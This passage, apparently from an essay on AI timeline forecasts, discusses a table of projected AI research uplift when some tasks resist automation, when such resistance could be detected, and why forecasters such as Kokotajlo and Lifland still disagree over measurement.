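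| Share of tasks that resist | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 5.0x | 20x |
| 3% | 1.9x | 4.5x | 12.7x |
| 10% | 1.8x | 3.6x | 6.9x |

Current estimates of uplift run from 1.4x to 4x, so nobody could tell 2.0x from 1.8x today. With readings accurate to half a doubling, a resistant tenth of the work would begin to show in the middle column, about 10 months from now if u − 1 doubles every five months. A resistant 3% would show only at the late stage, when the Automated Coder is already arriving on the simple curve. Researchers could learn something sooner by testing AI on the tasks they expect to be last, such as designing evaluations, which METR has tried, but they would have to guess those tasks correctly.

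Halstead suggests that the resistant part could be AI's unreliable judgment and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), which may already hold back uplift. If these improve more slowly than AI's technical skill and nothing else can make up for them, the uplift trend will bend once they become the main limit. Lifland worries similarly about training data, because the AI Futures Model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

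Other disagreements concern what a measurement means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people may expect the same benchmark scores and still have different timelines, because some of them think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. A new score then fits both views. Part of the 14-month gap over the required time horizon arises because Kokotajlo and Lifland count the length of a task differently when many people work on it in parallel. They could settle that part by agreeing on a rule, without new data.

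Under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that the two forecasts had not drawn closer and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning" and discussed how best to measure the gap, but did not name a milestone.
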